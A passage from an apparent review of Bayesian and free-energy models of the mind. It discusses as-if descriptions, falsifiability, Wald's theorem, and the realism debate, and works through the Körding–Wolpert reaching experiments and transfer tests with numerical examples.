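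*Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg, 2020) supplied both. It describes the governor as an agent that senses the angle of its arms and acts to bring it to a predicted value. The generative model is the core of the PID model, with the angle as the reading and the predicted angle as the reference. A very large α again fixes the estimate at the prediction. The precision of the reading is set to a constant divided by the flywheel's moment of inertia, which measures how hard the wheel is to speed up or slow down. With a suitable constant for the effect of action, the rule for reducing free energy becomes the standard equation for how the flywheel's speed changes near equilibrium.

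The match is exact, but they chose the precision to produce it. A heavier flywheel counts as a noisier measurement in this description, although the wheel's weight does not affect how accurately the arms register its speed. They also note that one could reverse the roles and treat the engine as an agent that controls its observations of the governor.

They conclude that the generative model belongs to the observer, and that looking for it inside the governor would be a "category mistake". Their equations support this without relying on general views about representation. The predicted angle is the resting angle for the engine's current load. If a worker connects another machine to the engine, the resting angle drops at once, before the arms have moved or the engine has slowed. The supposed prediction has changed but no part of the governor has, so the governor can't be storing it. The observer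 knows the new load and can calculate the new angle.

The relation between the arms' angle and the engine's speed is different, because it would exist even if nobody described it. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, describe the contrast as being a model versus having one. To an outside observer, the governor is a model of its environment. An animal that uses an internal model to predict its sensations has a model, and might also use it to imagine things that aren't happening. Seth and colleagues would accept the stronger description if it led to testable predictions that nobody would have made without it, and they regard the difference as one of degree.

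### The objection that free energy fits everything

The main criticism of free-energy descriptions is that they fit almost any system. For example, a block on a spring in thick oil moves towards its resting position at a speed proportional to its distance from that position. If an observer calls the resting position a prediction and the spring's stiffness a precision, the block's motion is gradient descent on free energy. Baltieri and colleagues caution their own field that if virtually anything can count as minimising prediction error, saying that a brain does so may explain little about cognition. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* similarly argues that variational free energy only measures how dissimilar a distribution is from another function, so any biological content has to come from elsewhere.

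Jelle Bruineberg and three co-authors raised a more specific complaint in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that statistically separates a system's inside from its outside, so that someone who knows the blanket's state can learn nothing more about the inside by observing the outside. Researchers can use blankets as tools for analysing data, but Bruineberg and colleagues object to treating the same blankets as real boundaries, such as the edge of a cell or a mind, without further argument.

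Seth and colleagues accept the warning but reply that the two uses lie on a continuum. A researcher can begin with a blanket as a convenience and then add details of the particular system, such as how a cell produces its own membrane. Each added detail makes the model's claims about causes more specific, so more of the model can be wrong. This answers the charge that free-energy models must be empty, but it also concedes much of the criticism, because the added details are what evidence would support or refute. Nobody has added such details to the models of the spring, the PID controller or the governor.

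### Whether a mind can approximate Bayes

Many psychologists who build Bayesian models now say that the mind approximates Bayesian inference. In *Approximating Bayes?*, the philosopher Arnon Levy (2025) asks what it means to approximate one computation by executing another. He considers three interpretations and finds problems with each. He thinks these problems undermine both one of the main reasons for adopting the Bayesian approach and its top-down method of starting from the ideal solution and working towards mechanisms.

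Levy's earlier paper, *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, argues that when people properly call something an approximation, at least one of two conditions usually holds. Either an agent is trying to solve a problem with less effort than the full solution would take, or the method comes close to the correct answer under well-specified conditions, often as close as one likes. A physicist who simulates the orbits of several planets typically meets both conditions.

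Levy's main example is a model of how people judge whether a tower of bricks will fall. The model assumes that people run a rough physical simulation a few times, with random variations to reflect their uncertainty, and base their answer on the results. The modellers estimated that people's performance was consistent with three to seven runs. Levy argues that this meets neither condition, because the modellers don't usually suppose that people deliberately take a short cut, and a physicist would run such a simulation many more times. In his view the mind "simply works as it does", and he suspects that researchers see that a model containing an approximation fits the mind and wrongly conclude that the mind itself approximates.

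Levy is right that the model's success doesn't establish the second claim. But his first condition isn't necessary, as he acknowledges. The fraction 22/7 approximates pi to within 0.05 per cent, although a fraction can't attempt to do so. A claim about outputs depends on how close they are to the exact Bayesian answer, and the number of samples is a poor measure of that.

In the room example, the exact posterior has mean 22 and variance 2. Someone who reports one random draw from it has an expected squared error of 4, no better than repeating the thermometer's reading. Averaging three draws reduces the error to 2.67, and averaging seven reduces it to 2.29, compared with 2 for the exact Bayesian. Averaging seven draws therefore comes quite close to exact inference for this purpose, but such small samples are poor for judging rare events. If a tower has a 1 in 20 chance of falling, someone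 who runs five simulations will see no fall 77 per cent of the time.

Beliefs can also be incoherent even when their average error is small. In an experiment Levy cites, people judged a tower more likely to fall with its bricks landing in a certain way than to fall at all. Defenders of the simulation model proposed that people sometimes simulate only part of the scene, which saves effort. This may explain the mistake, but no probability distribution allows these judgements.

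Some researchers reply that such shortcuts are rational for a mind with limited resources. Levy answers that this changes the question from whether beliefs fit the evidence to whether thinking serves the thinker's goals. The controller that is penalised for confidence illustrates the difference. Its estimates are, by design, worse than the evidence allows, but its total loss, including the penalty for inference, is lower than if it had estimated correctly. Calling it "approximately Bayesian" leaves unclear whether the term refers to its efficient control or its poor estimates.

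The best available answer to Levy is to specify which output is close to the Bayesian one, by how much, and under what conditions. The integral controller in the rod machine meets this standard once the effects of its starting point fade, provided that the drift and noise stay as assumed. A claim about the steps that produce the output needs separate evidence. In *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science*, Zednik and Jäkel offer a way to defend the top-down method on these terms. Researchers start from an optimal solution and adjust it to reach testable hypotheses about algorithms and brain mechanisms. The optimal solution can therefore be useful even if the mind is not nearly optimal.

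### When approximation is also too hard

Psychologists turned to approximations largely because exact Bayesian calculations take too long. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij point out in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that approximating doesn't generally solve this problem. Their example is finding the most probable explanation. The input is a set of observations, a set of hypotheses that may each be true or false, and a network of probabilities connecting them. The task is to find which combination of true and false hypotheses is most probable given the observations.

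Thirty hypotheses have about a billion combinations, and each further hypothesis doubles the number. Finding the most probable combination is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case in reasonable time would also solve a large class of other difficult problems. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Kwisthout and colleagues cite proofs that finding a combination with nearly the highest probability is also NP-hard. Finding one whose probability reaches a fixed level between 0 and 1 is NP-hard too, however low the level.

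Modellers may find this surprising, because their approximate algorithms often run quickly and give good answers. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that the algorithms do this only on some inputs, while the models are meant to cover more. If the network has a restricted structure, even the exact calculation can be fast. In a chain where each hypothesis depends directly only on the one before it, a computer can work along the links and compare four combinations at each. Thirty hypotheses have 29 links, so it compares 116 combinations in total.

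Kwisthout and colleagues don't discuss as-if descriptions, which say only that the mind behaves as if it had done the Bayesian calculation. But their result bears on such descriptions, because the proofs concern the relation between inputs and outputs, not a particular series of steps. If a brain quickly produced the right answer for every network, and a computer could simulate that brain efficiently, the computer could quickly solve an NP-hard problem. Leaving the mechanism out of the description doesn't remove this difficulty. *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science* argues that a model without a mechanism can be interpreted either as a true claim about the system or as a mere tool. If an as-if description is interpreted as a true claim about all inputs, it requires outputs that no efficient mechanism is likely to produce.

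A description limited to certain inputs avoids this problem. The linear-Gaussian tasks for which simple controllers can be exactly Bayesian are among the easy cases. Olivos Castillo and colleagues note that the work of updating a belief in such tasks grows with the cube of the number of dimensions, so doubling the dimensions multiplies the work by eight. By comparison, adding thirty yes-or-no hypotheses multiplies the number of combinations by about a billion. The proofs also concern the hardest cases, so a system may still come close to the Bayesian answer on most of the inputs it meets.

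## What an as-if description predicts, and whether it can be wrong

When a system's outputs are close to the Bayesian answer, an observer can predict its behaviour without knowing how it works. The observer specifies what the system is for, which prior suits its surroundings and how noisy its information is, then calculates the best response and expects the system to give it.

Suppose a controller sets the heating in a greenhouse once each evening. It receives a forecast of the night's lowest temperature and chooses which temperature to prepare for. An observer who has never looked inside the controller finds from local weather records that the lows at this time of year have a mean of 10 degrees and a variance of 9, and that the forecasts have an error variance of 3. The lows and the forecast errors are both roughly Gaussian. If tonight's forecast is 6 degrees, the weight on it is 9 / (9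 + 3) = 0.75, and the posterior mean is 10 + 0.75 × (6 − 10) = 7 degrees. If too much heat and too little are equally bad, the best choice is to prepare for 7 degrees.

The goal matters as much as the prior. Suppose that each degree of cold costs the grower three times as much in lost plants as a degree of unnecessary heat costs in fuel. The best choice is then the temperature that the night has only a one in four chance of falling below. The posterior variance is 2.25, so the standard deviation is 1.5, and this temperature is about 1 degree below the mean. The observer therefore expects the controller to prepare for 6. For any forecast, the expected setting is approximately

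setting = 0.75 × forecast + 1.5

The observer needed weather records and the price of fuel, but did not need the controller's wiring diagram. The same calculation applies to any competent controller for that greenhouse, whether it does arithmetic or looks up answers in a printed table, and to forecasts that nobody has yet seen the controller receive.

### Friedman's billiard player and Dennett's intentional stance

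The economist Milton Friedman defended such predictions in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), using the example of an expert billiard player. He suggested predicting the player's shots by supposing that the player knows the formulas for the balls' paths and can judge the angles accurately by eye. He didn't think that players do this mathematics. He was confident in the predictions because he believed that people who couldn't reach essentially the same result in some way would not be expert players. He argued similarly that firms behave as if they had calculated how to maximize their profits.

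Taken literally, the billiard model implies that the player does mental arithmetic, which is false. *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning* deals with this by giving each model a scope, which sets which of its implications count as predictions. The billiard model's scope would include the shots and exclude the player's thoughts.

An essay on the economics website Evonomics argues that Friedman's argument is circular and that we learn nothing about billiard players from his analogy. If an expert is defined as somebody who plays the right shots, then it is true by definition that experts play them. But a prediction about the next shot isn't true by definition, since a player who has potted a hundred balls can still miss. The player's record supports the prediction only for shots like those already played. On a table with a slower cloth, the formulas give more forceful shots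 immediately, whereas a real player might need several misses to adjust.

Daniel Dennett extended the method to anything that one can usefully treat as rational. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he works out what a system ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predicts that it will act accordingly. To explain why one may ignore the mechanism, he imagines Martians who can calculate the movement of every particle on Earth. They could predict every movement of someone telephoning a broker to buy shares, but unless they also considered beliefs and aims, they wouldn't see that the person could have placed the order in countless other physical ways with the same result. Dennett was willing to treat even a thermostat this way, though he pointed out that its "beliefs" are hardly about temperature, since the same device could control the water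 level in a tank.

A common objection is that the method applies to everything. Rescorla, in *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2024), adapts Dennett's example of a lectern that stays where it is. One could say that the lectern wants to be in the best place in the universe and is confident that it is already there. Rescorla rejects this description because it adds nothing to an explanation based on inertia. Dennett likewise thought that attributing beliefs to a lectern doesn't help an observer predict its behaviour.

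By this standard, the value of a Bayesian description depends on what else the observer knows. A technician with a circuit diagram of the greenhouse controller can predict tonight's setting without a Bayesian description, but would find one useful for predicting what a rival manufacturer's controller will do, or for working out how the setting should change if the forecasts became less accurate.

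### Errors, delays and limits

Reasoning from a system's goal predicts how the system would respond if it did its job as well as the evidence allows, so it can't predict how a particular mechanism falls short. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues accept this in a footnote in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* (2012), where they write that a correct account of a mechanism should fit behaviour better than a correct account of its function, because the mechanism causes deviations that the function doesn't explain.

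Delays can cause such deviations. If the rod machine has a perfect gauge, the Bayesian gain is 1. When the disturbance rises by 1 unit and stays there, one rod comes out too long and the next is correct. But suppose each reading reaches the controller one rod late. The second rod is then also too long, and the controller corrects for both. The errors are 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, and this sequence repeats forever. An operator who knew about the delay would remember having already made the correction and would not repeat it, so only two rods would be bad. Even a Bayesian calculation that included the delay would therefore mispredict this controller.

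Another problem, called integrator windup, arises at the limits of the machine's range. If the blade of the earlier controller, with a gain of 0.5, can't move more than 5 units from its neutral position, a disturbance of 8 leaves an error of 3 that the blade can't remove. The controller keeps adding to its running sum, so after ten more rods its stored output has gone from −5 to −20, while the blade is still at −5. If the disturbance then disappears, the machine cuts seven rods 5 units too short before the stored output returns to the blade's range. A Bayesian operator who could see the blade's position would cut the third rod after the disturbance disappeared only about 2 units too short. Within the blade's range, the controller and the operator give identical outputs, so testing there wouldn't reveal the difference.

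### Wald's complete class theorem

A more basic complaint about as-if descriptions is that they can't be wrong, because some prior will fit whatever the system does. A theorem the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s gives this complaint some support.

The complete class theorem concerns rules for choosing an action after seeing data. One rule beats another if it does at least as well on average whatever the truth is, and better on average for at least one possible truth. Under certain conditions, every rule that no other rule beats is the Bayesian rule for some prior, or a limit of such rules. These conditions are met, for example, when there are finitely many possible truths, data and actions, and people may also choose between rules at random.

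The two urns provide a small example. As before, a marble from urn A is green with probability 0.6 and a marble from urn B with probability 0.2, and all the others are yellow. Somebody sees one marble and names the urn. There are four rules that don't involve chance:

| Rule | Chance of error if the urn is A | Chance of error if the urn is B | Prior on A for which the rule is Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
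| Always say A | 0 | 1 | At least 2/3 |
| Always say B | 1 | 0 | At most 1/4 |
| Say A after green, B after yellow | 0.4 | 0.2 | From 1/4 to 2/3 |
| Say B after green, A after yellow | 0.6 | 0.8 | None |

Only the last rule is not justified by any prior, and the third rule does better than it for both urns. Even someone who names urn A without looking at the marble counts as a Bayesian with a strong prior for that urn.

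Plotting each rule as a point, with its two chances of error as the coordinates, shows why the theorem holds here. Choosing between rules at random gives the points in between, so the available points form a solid shape without dents. A rule that no other rule beats lies on the shape's lower left edge. A straight line can always touch the shape at that point without cutting into it, and the line's slope gives the odds of a prior for which the rule is best.

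When there are infinitely many possibilities, a rule that no other rule beats may be only a limit of Bayesian rules. Suppose a person repeats a noisy thermometer's reading as their estimate of the temperature. For a single temperature, no other rule has a lower expected squared error at every possible true value. The Bayesian weight on the reading approaches 1 as the prior gets wider but never reaches it. Charles Stein proved in 1956 that when someone estimates three or more unrelated quantities together, a different rule has a lower expected total squared error than repeating the readings, whatever the true values are.

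The theorem therefore leaves Bayesian descriptions with some content, but not much. Calling someone Bayesian for some prior implies little more than that no other rule would serve them better in every possible case. It doesn't imply that the prior matches the world, or that the person would use the same prior in another task.

Fixing the prior restores much of the description's predictive content. If the experimenter is known to pick urn A with probability 0.4, and all mistakes are equally bad, only the third rule is Bayesian. But we must also fix how bad each mistake is. Even with this prior, always saying A is the best rule if wrongly rejecting A is more than three times as bad as wrongly rejecting B.

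### Priors chosen after the data

In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Bowers and Davis argued that Bayesian models of the mind are unfalsifiable because modellers can change priors, likelihoods and utility functions in many arbitrary ways to fit whatever data they obtain. They also argued that the models rarely predict data better than non-Bayesian alternatives. They called many of these models "just so" stories because such mathematics can make almost any behaviour look optimal. In their view, many of the important constraints on psychological theories come from biology, evolution and the way the brain processes information, rather than from an analysis of what a mind ought to do.

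Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson explained several illusions of motion by assuming that the visual system expects slow movement. Hammett and colleagues, quoted in Colombo and Seriès's *Bayes in the Brain* (2012), complained that such a model might be "little more than a re-description of the data", since a modeller can choose the prior to fit the observations. Yet they had also reported evidence that they considered inconsistent with a Bayesian account of speed perception. That evidence could contradict the model with its stated prior, so their complaint is about the freedom to choose a new prior afterwards.

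Griffiths and colleagues replied to Bowers and Davis by distinguishing models from frameworks. A model makes specific assumptions about one phenomenon, and an experiment can contradict it. A framework is a general approach to building models. Experiments can't refute it directly, but researchers can abandon it if its models need constant patching and produce few correct new predictions. Griffiths and colleagues say that this is equally true of the theory of natural selection and the germ theory of disease. They also describe a Bayesian model as a hypothesis about which problem people are solving, and deny that the goal is usually to show that people are optimal.

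They add that other models have just as much freedom, but it is less visible. People recognize common words more easily than rare ones, and the ease of recognition depends on the logarithm of a word's frequency. Modellers who use neural networks often build this logarithm in because it fits the data. A Bayesian model of reading instead takes each word's prior probability from counts of how often it occurs, and the logarithmic relation follows.

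This is a good answer to the claim that Bayesian models are unfalsifiable in principle, but it doesn't show how often modellers choose their priors before seeing the results. In their rejoinder, Bowers and Davis argue that even a successful model provides little evidence for its particular prior and likelihood, because another pair would probably fit just as well, and they point to many theories built around data already collected. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* similarly reports that several probabilistic models often apply to the same task, that only some of them agree with the data, and that published fits sometimes depend on unprincipled choices made after the fact. If some of the models disagree with the data, each of them could have been wrong, but a problem arises when a researcher reports only the one that fitted.

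### Fixing the prior in advance

The greenhouse example shows how much an independent measurement helps. The controller's behaviour is a straight line, defined by two numbers, its slope and its height. The description has four: the prior's mean and variance, the variance of the forecast errors, and the ratio of the two costs. If the observer may choose all four freely, they can fit any line with a slope between 0 and 1 in infinitely many ways.

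Weather records determine the prior, and comparing old forecasts with the actual lows determines the noise, so the slope must be 0.75. An observer who doesn't know the costs can estimate their ratio from a single evening, then test the as-if description on each later evening. A controller that prepares for 6 degrees after a forecast of 6 should prepare for 12 after a forecast of 14. A controller that copied the forecast would also prepare for 6 on the first evening, but for 14 on the second.

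Researchers have used the same method on people. Griffiths and colleagues cite a study in which Griffiths and Tenenbaum collected real-world data on how various quantities are distributed and derived the model's predictions directly from those data. A poor fit would have counted against the claim that people know these distributions and use them well.

Sometimes nobody can measure the prior directly, such as when it reflects a person's whole past experience. Colombo and Seriès suggest a transfer test, in which the prior is estimated from behaviour in one task and then kept fixed to predict behaviour in another. They warn that this may not be feasible, because the prior and the costs may be specific to the original task. Estimating them from behaviour is not by itself evidence for the Bayesian description. In one experiment they describe, Körding and Wolpert inferred from people's movements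 how much different errors seemed to matter to them. The apparent cost rose roughly with the square of the error when errors were small, and more slowly when they were large. But Körding and Wolpert had assumed from the start that people minimize some cost, so the curve tests that assumption only if it also predicts behaviour in other tasks.

### What a successful model shows about the mechanism

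People who agree that a Bayesian model has passed such a test may still disagree about what it reveals. They often frame the disagreement using the three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr described in *Vision* (1982). The computational level covers what a system does and why, the algorithmic level covers the steps it follows, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry them out. At the computational level, the greenhouse controller chooses the setting with the lowest expected cost. Its algorithm could perform a full Bayesian calculation, multiply by 0.75 and then add 1.5, or search through a table. A microchip could implement any of these algorithms.

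Griffiths and colleagues say that most Bayesian models of cognition belong to the computational level. They compare such a model to aerodynamics, which explains what a bird's wing must achieve without describing its muscles and bones. They also describe a memory model that approximates Bayesian inference by storing past examples and activating those that resemble the present case. The stored examples serve as the prior and similarity serves as the likelihood, but the terms "prior" and "likelihood" appear only in the proof that the method works.

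Rescorla defends realism, the view that when a Bayesian model succeeds in explaining behaviour, we have reason to believe that the mind has the states the model describes. He compares this to believing in subatomic particles because physics explains so much. In his view, the prior and the likelihood are real mental states that combine with sensory input to cause an approximate posterior. He calls their encoding "implicit" because a brain can't list the probabilities of infinitely many possibilities, but he is defending what this report calls explicit inference.

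The philosopher Ned Block objects that evolution favours good behaviour however an organism produces it. He cites an experiment in which Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh divided the roots of pea plants between two pots with the same average nutrient level. The level stayed constant in one pot and varied in the other. The plants grew more roots in the constant pot when the average was high and in the variable pot when it was low. A person weighing the risks might choose the same way, but pea plants have no nervous system. Block thinks human perception might likewise behave as if it represented probabilities without doing so.

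Rescorla agrees about the plants. He replies that a machine can respond to how often a coin lands heads without having degrees of belief, and that nobody has produced a Bayesian model of root growth with a stated prior and likelihood, let alone one that makes accurate numerical predictions. The rod machine is a harder case for him. A Bayesian model exactly predicts the machine's output for every sequence of readings within its range, yet the machine has no separate prior or likelihood. Rescorla can answer that integral control explains the machine equally well and is simpler. His argument then depends on there being no equally good non-Bayesian explanation of perception, and he acknowledges that somebody may find one.

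Rescorla also argues from how people's responses change. Petzschner and Glasauer asked people in virtual reality to use their own movement to judge distances. Their estimates shifted towards the average distance in the session, although they received no feedback after a few practice trials. A realist can explain this as the prior moving to match recent experience. Block replies that a system that simulates the effect of a prior might also simulate the effect of a change in it. Rescorla considers this too vague to be a rival explanation and asks for a specific model.

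A simple device can produce at least part of the effect by always answering with the midpoint between the current reading and the average of its past readings. A reading of 14 produces an answer of 12 in a session that averages 10, and 17 in a session that averages 20. Rescorla could reasonably call the running average a stored prior mean. But the device doesn't store how widely the distances vary. If the noise and the distances both have variance 4, the correct weight on the reading is one half. If the distances have variance 12 instead, the Bayesian weight is three quarters, and the answer in the session that averages 10 should be 13, but the device would still answer 12. A shift in the answers when the average changes is therefore weaker evidence for realism than a suitable change in the weight when the variance changes.

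Colombo and Seriès reject realism for now and favour instrumentalism, the view that Bayesian models are tools for predicting and organizing data about behaviour. Their main example is an experiment by Ernst and Banks on how people combine sight and touch to judge height. The Bayesian prediction was accurate, but the researchers were comparing people's performance with a standard, not investigating the process behind it. Colombo and Seriès add that modellers usually choose priors and loss functions to keep the mathematics simple. Unlike Griffiths and colleagues, they place the models at the algorithmic level, as one class of methods for producing an estimate. They allow that a model could gradually become a description of the mechanism if it began to predict what neurons do.

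A model may be more than a convenient fiction even when its mechanism is in doubt. *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science* argues that a model without a mechanism can be true, and supports this by pointing out that biologists accept explanations based on what is optimal as genuine. The Bayesian description of the rod machine, for example, correctly describes the relation between readings and outputs within the blade's range, and it explains why a gain of 0.5 works better than a gain of 0.2.

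Zednik and Jäkel (2014), in *How does Bayesian reverse-engineering work?*, think that neither realism nor instrumentalism explains how researchers could get from a Bayesian model to a mechanism. They consider the evidence for realism weak, and they think instrumentalism gives no guidance because infinitely many algorithms compute the same function. They propose a pragmatic view, in which a Bayesian model helps researchers decide where to look for a mechanism. Once researchers describe a task as Bayesian inference, they can borrow methods that statisticians and computer scientists have developed for it.

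John Anderson proposed a Bayesian model of how people sort objects into categories and paired it with an algorithm borrowed from artificial intelligence. Sanborn and colleagues later showed that this algorithm isn't guaranteed to stay close to the Bayesian answer outside the cases Anderson had considered, and they tested two alternatives from statistics. One of these, a particle filter, keeps a limited set of guesses and favours those that fit new evidence. They found it was the most plausible match for human behaviour. None of the three algorithms has to store the full prior distribution or apply Bayes' rule to it directly.

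Zednik and Jäkel acknowledge that this strategy can fail, since the right algorithm may be one that no engineer has invented. It can also succeed only in part. Someone who used the Bayesian model to guide a search inside the rod machine would find the estimated disturbance but not its variance.

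## Experiments on whether people use Bayes' rule explicitly

Psychologists can't look inside a person for a stored variance, as a technician can with the rod machine, so they usually infer the mechanism from behaviour, often by measuring how close people come to the best possible performance. In *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, Maloney and Mamassian (2009) accept that calling perception Bayesian inference requires evidence of near-optimal performance, but they consider such evidence weak. They show that a process with little resemblance to Bayesian decision theory can combine perceptual cues almost optimally.

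People could give Bayesian answers without using Bayes' rule by learning a table of responses through trial and error. Suppose somebody repeatedly uses an unreliable cue to guess where an object is hidden, and sees the true position after every guess. For each cue, they adjust their response until their errors average zero. The response then equals the average true position on the trials with that cue, which is the posterior mean. With enough practice, the learner gives the Bayesian answer to every familiar cue without storing a prior or a noise level.

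### Reaching with a shifted cursor

Körding and Wolpert (2004), in *Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning*, dealt with this problem by withholding some of the answers such a learner would need. They had ten people reach for a target 20 centimetres away with a finger they couldn't see. A cursor represented the finger, but at the start of each reach the software hid the cursor and shifted it sideways. The shifts followed a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 1 centimetre to the right and a standard deviation of 0.5 centimetres. To land the cursor on the target, people had to end each reach the same distance from the target in the opposite direction.

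Halfway through the reach, the cursor's position appeared for a tenth of a second on most trials. On half of all trials it appeared as a clear dot. The other half were split equally between a moderately spread cloud of 25 dots, a cloud twice as wide, and no display. People saw the cursor's final position only on the trials with a clear dot. Each person made 2,000 reaches, and Körding and Wolpert analysed the last 1,000. Afterwards, everyone said they had been unaware of the shift.

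Körding and Wolpert compared three rules that people might have followed. Somebody who corrected fully for the shift they saw would hit the target on average, however blurred the flash, but with more scatter than necessary. A Bayesian would instead use

estimated shift = 1 + weight × (seen shift − 1), where weight = 0.25 / (0.25 + noise variance)

and would rely less on the flash as it became more blurred. Somebody who had learned a mapping from flashes to corrections could have learned it only on the clear trials, where they saw the result. If they applied it to the clouds as well, the weight would be the same in every condition.

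The weight fell as the blur increased, which fits only the Bayesian rule. When there was no flash, people pointed 0.97 centimetres to the left of the target on average, close to the 1 centimetre that the prior requires. The following weights and misses come from putting Körding and Wolpert's noise estimates into the formula:

| Flash | Estimated noise (standard deviation, cm) | Weight on the seen shift | Average miss when the shift is 2 cm |
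|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dot | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.34 cm |
| Narrower cloud | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.64 cm |
| Wider cloud | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.72 cm |

These numbers are less impressive than they look, because Körding and Wolpert assumed people were Bayesian when they calculated the noise from people's misses. They acknowledge that a quantitative test would require measuring sensory noise before people combine what they sense with a prior, which is difficult because even newcomers to the task bring a prior of their own. They therefore claim only a qualitative match. Some of that match didn't depend on the fitted noise. For example, the average miss was close to zero when the shift was 1 centimetre.

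The result counts against a mapping that ignores blur, but a person might have a lifelong habit of correcting less when they see less clearly. This habit, combined with a memory of the average shift, would also make the weight fall as blur increases. Changing the spread of the shifts would help to separate the two explanations, since the habit alone would not make the weight change with the spread.

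In a second experiment, six other people faced shifts that clustered around two values 4 centimetres apart. The Bayesian response to such a prior is a curve instead of a straight line, and people's responses followed such a curve. A Bayesian model fitted to their responses put the two clusters 4.8 centimetres apart. But these people saw the final position on every trial, and the flash always had the same blur, so they could have learned the whole curve by trial and error. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can learn a complicated response than that they store a complicated prior.

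### A reanalysis of the reaching data

Duffy, Igan and colleagues (2021), in *On Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning*, analysed the individual reaches that Körding and Wolpert had averaged. On trials without a flash, people's pointing depended on the last shift whose outcome they had seen. They pointed about 0.29 centimetres further to the left for each extra centimetre in that shift. Duffy and colleagues found no such influence from the average of all the shifts seen so far, and concluded that people were biased towards recent events and hadn't learned the distribution of shifts.

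The first finding is informative, but the second is weak evidence. By the last 1,000 reaches, each person had seen the outcome of about 500 shifts, so the running average differed from 1 centimetre by only about 0.02 centimetres. With so little variation, the analysis could hardly detect an effect. Its estimate of the influence was 0.33 with a standard error of 0.90, which is compatible both with no influence and with complete dependence on the average.

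The integral controller's rule, which moves a stored estimate part of the way towards each new measurement, would also produce a recency bias. With a gain of 0.29, the estimate would still centre on 1 centimetre, as people's pointing did. The rule would be right for somebody who believed that the average shift drifted by about 0.17 centimetres between one observed shift and the next. The average didn't drift, so following the rule would raise the mean squared error on trials without a flash by about 17 per cent. People therefore seem to have learned the mean imperfectly, but the data don't show whether they also stored a variance.

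Duffy and colleagues also claimed that people were more sensitive to the clouds than to the clear dot, the opposite of the original result. They calculated where the cursor would have landed if the flash had shown the shift correctly, and measured how strongly this landing point depended on the position of the flash. The coefficients were 0.32 for the clear dot, 0.44 for the narrower cloud and 0.48 for the wider one. Somebody who trusted the flash completely would always steer this landing point onto the target, so their coefficient would be zero. The larger coefficients for the clouds therefore appear to mean that people corrected less when they saw a cloud, as Körding and Wolpert had reported.

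The published version, by Duffy, Hertel and colleagues (2022), makes the weaker claim that the individual reaches don't show greater sensitivity to smaller flashes. Both versions also dispute how accurately the flashes showed the cursor's position. This concern is more serious because the relation between the flashes and the cursor's position differed between conditions, and people had no way to learn it for the clouds.

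### How a transfer test works

Maloney and Mamassian proposed a transfer test, in which people practise with certain combinations of prior, noise and payoffs and are then given a new one. A person who stores the prior, noise and payoffs separately can recombine them at once, but a person who has learned only the responses has to learn new ones.

Suppose a hidden object's position has a variance of 1 in one setting (the narrow prior) and 4 in another (the wide prior), and the noise in the cue to its position has a variance of 1 or 4. People practise with the narrow prior and low noise, where the Bayesian weight on the cue is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, and with the wide prior and high noise, where it is 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5. The experimenter then combines the wide prior with low noise, for which the correct weight is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8.

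| System | Weight during practice | Weight on the first new trials | Weight after long practice with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit inference | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Lookup table | 0.5 | No entry yet, perhaps 0.5 from a similar case | 0.8 |
| Fixed gain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

During practice, the three systems perform equally well. Experimenters often withhold feedback during the test so that the missing entry can't be added to a table. Changing the payoffs provides a similar test. If the penalty for missing on the left becomes three times the penalty for missing on the right, an explicit Bayesian should aim further to the right from the next trial onwards, by an amount that depends on the posterior variance. A table of old aiming points would produce the same aim as before.

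Neither passing nor failing the test is conclusive. A person might pass by using a somewhat flexible rule without storing probabilities, or fail because they misjudged how noisy the new cue was. Experimenters therefore need to examine the size of the change in weight as well as its direction.

Test results also depend on how long people have had to learn the prior. Berniker, Voss and Kording (2010), in *Learning Priors for Bayesian Computations in the Nervous System*, switched the distribution of target locations partway through an estimation task. People quickly learned the new mean but took longer to learn the new variance. Some of this delay is unavoidable, because even an ideal statistician's estimate of the variance from 20 observations would have a standard error of about a third of the variance. If a test came too soon after a switch, someone using Bayes' rule explicitly could appear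 to be following a habit.

### What happened when people met new combinations

*How much to trust the senses* (Sato and Kording, 2014) reports a result that favours explicit inference. For 400 trials with feedback, people estimated positions under one prior, either narrow or wide, from cues with either low or high noise. The prior then switched to the other width, and for 200 trials people saw it with only one noise level. When cues with the other noise level returned, without feedback, people immediately weighted them differently than they had under the old prior.

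*Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* (Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues, 2020) treats this as evidence that people used probabilities and not a table. The result rules out a table with independent entries, but people might instead have learned from the 200 trials to trust every cue slightly more or less than before. In the example above, switching from the narrow prior to the wide one raises the Bayesian weight from 0.5 to 0.8 for low noise and from 0.2 to 0.5 for high noise. Someone who had relearned only the low-noise weight could still change the high-noise weight in the right direction by raising all their weights together.

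Kiryakova and colleagues then ran a harder test, in which 26 people guessed the horizontal position of an octopus from eight scattered dots, described in the instructions as its tentacles. White and black octopuses appeared in different parts of the screen, and one kind stayed closer to its usual position than the other. People completed 900 trials with low or medium scatter and 600 more that also included high scatter, with feedback throughout. For the octopus that moved around more, the Bayesian weight on the dots should fall from about 0.85 at medium scatter to 0.58 at high scatter.

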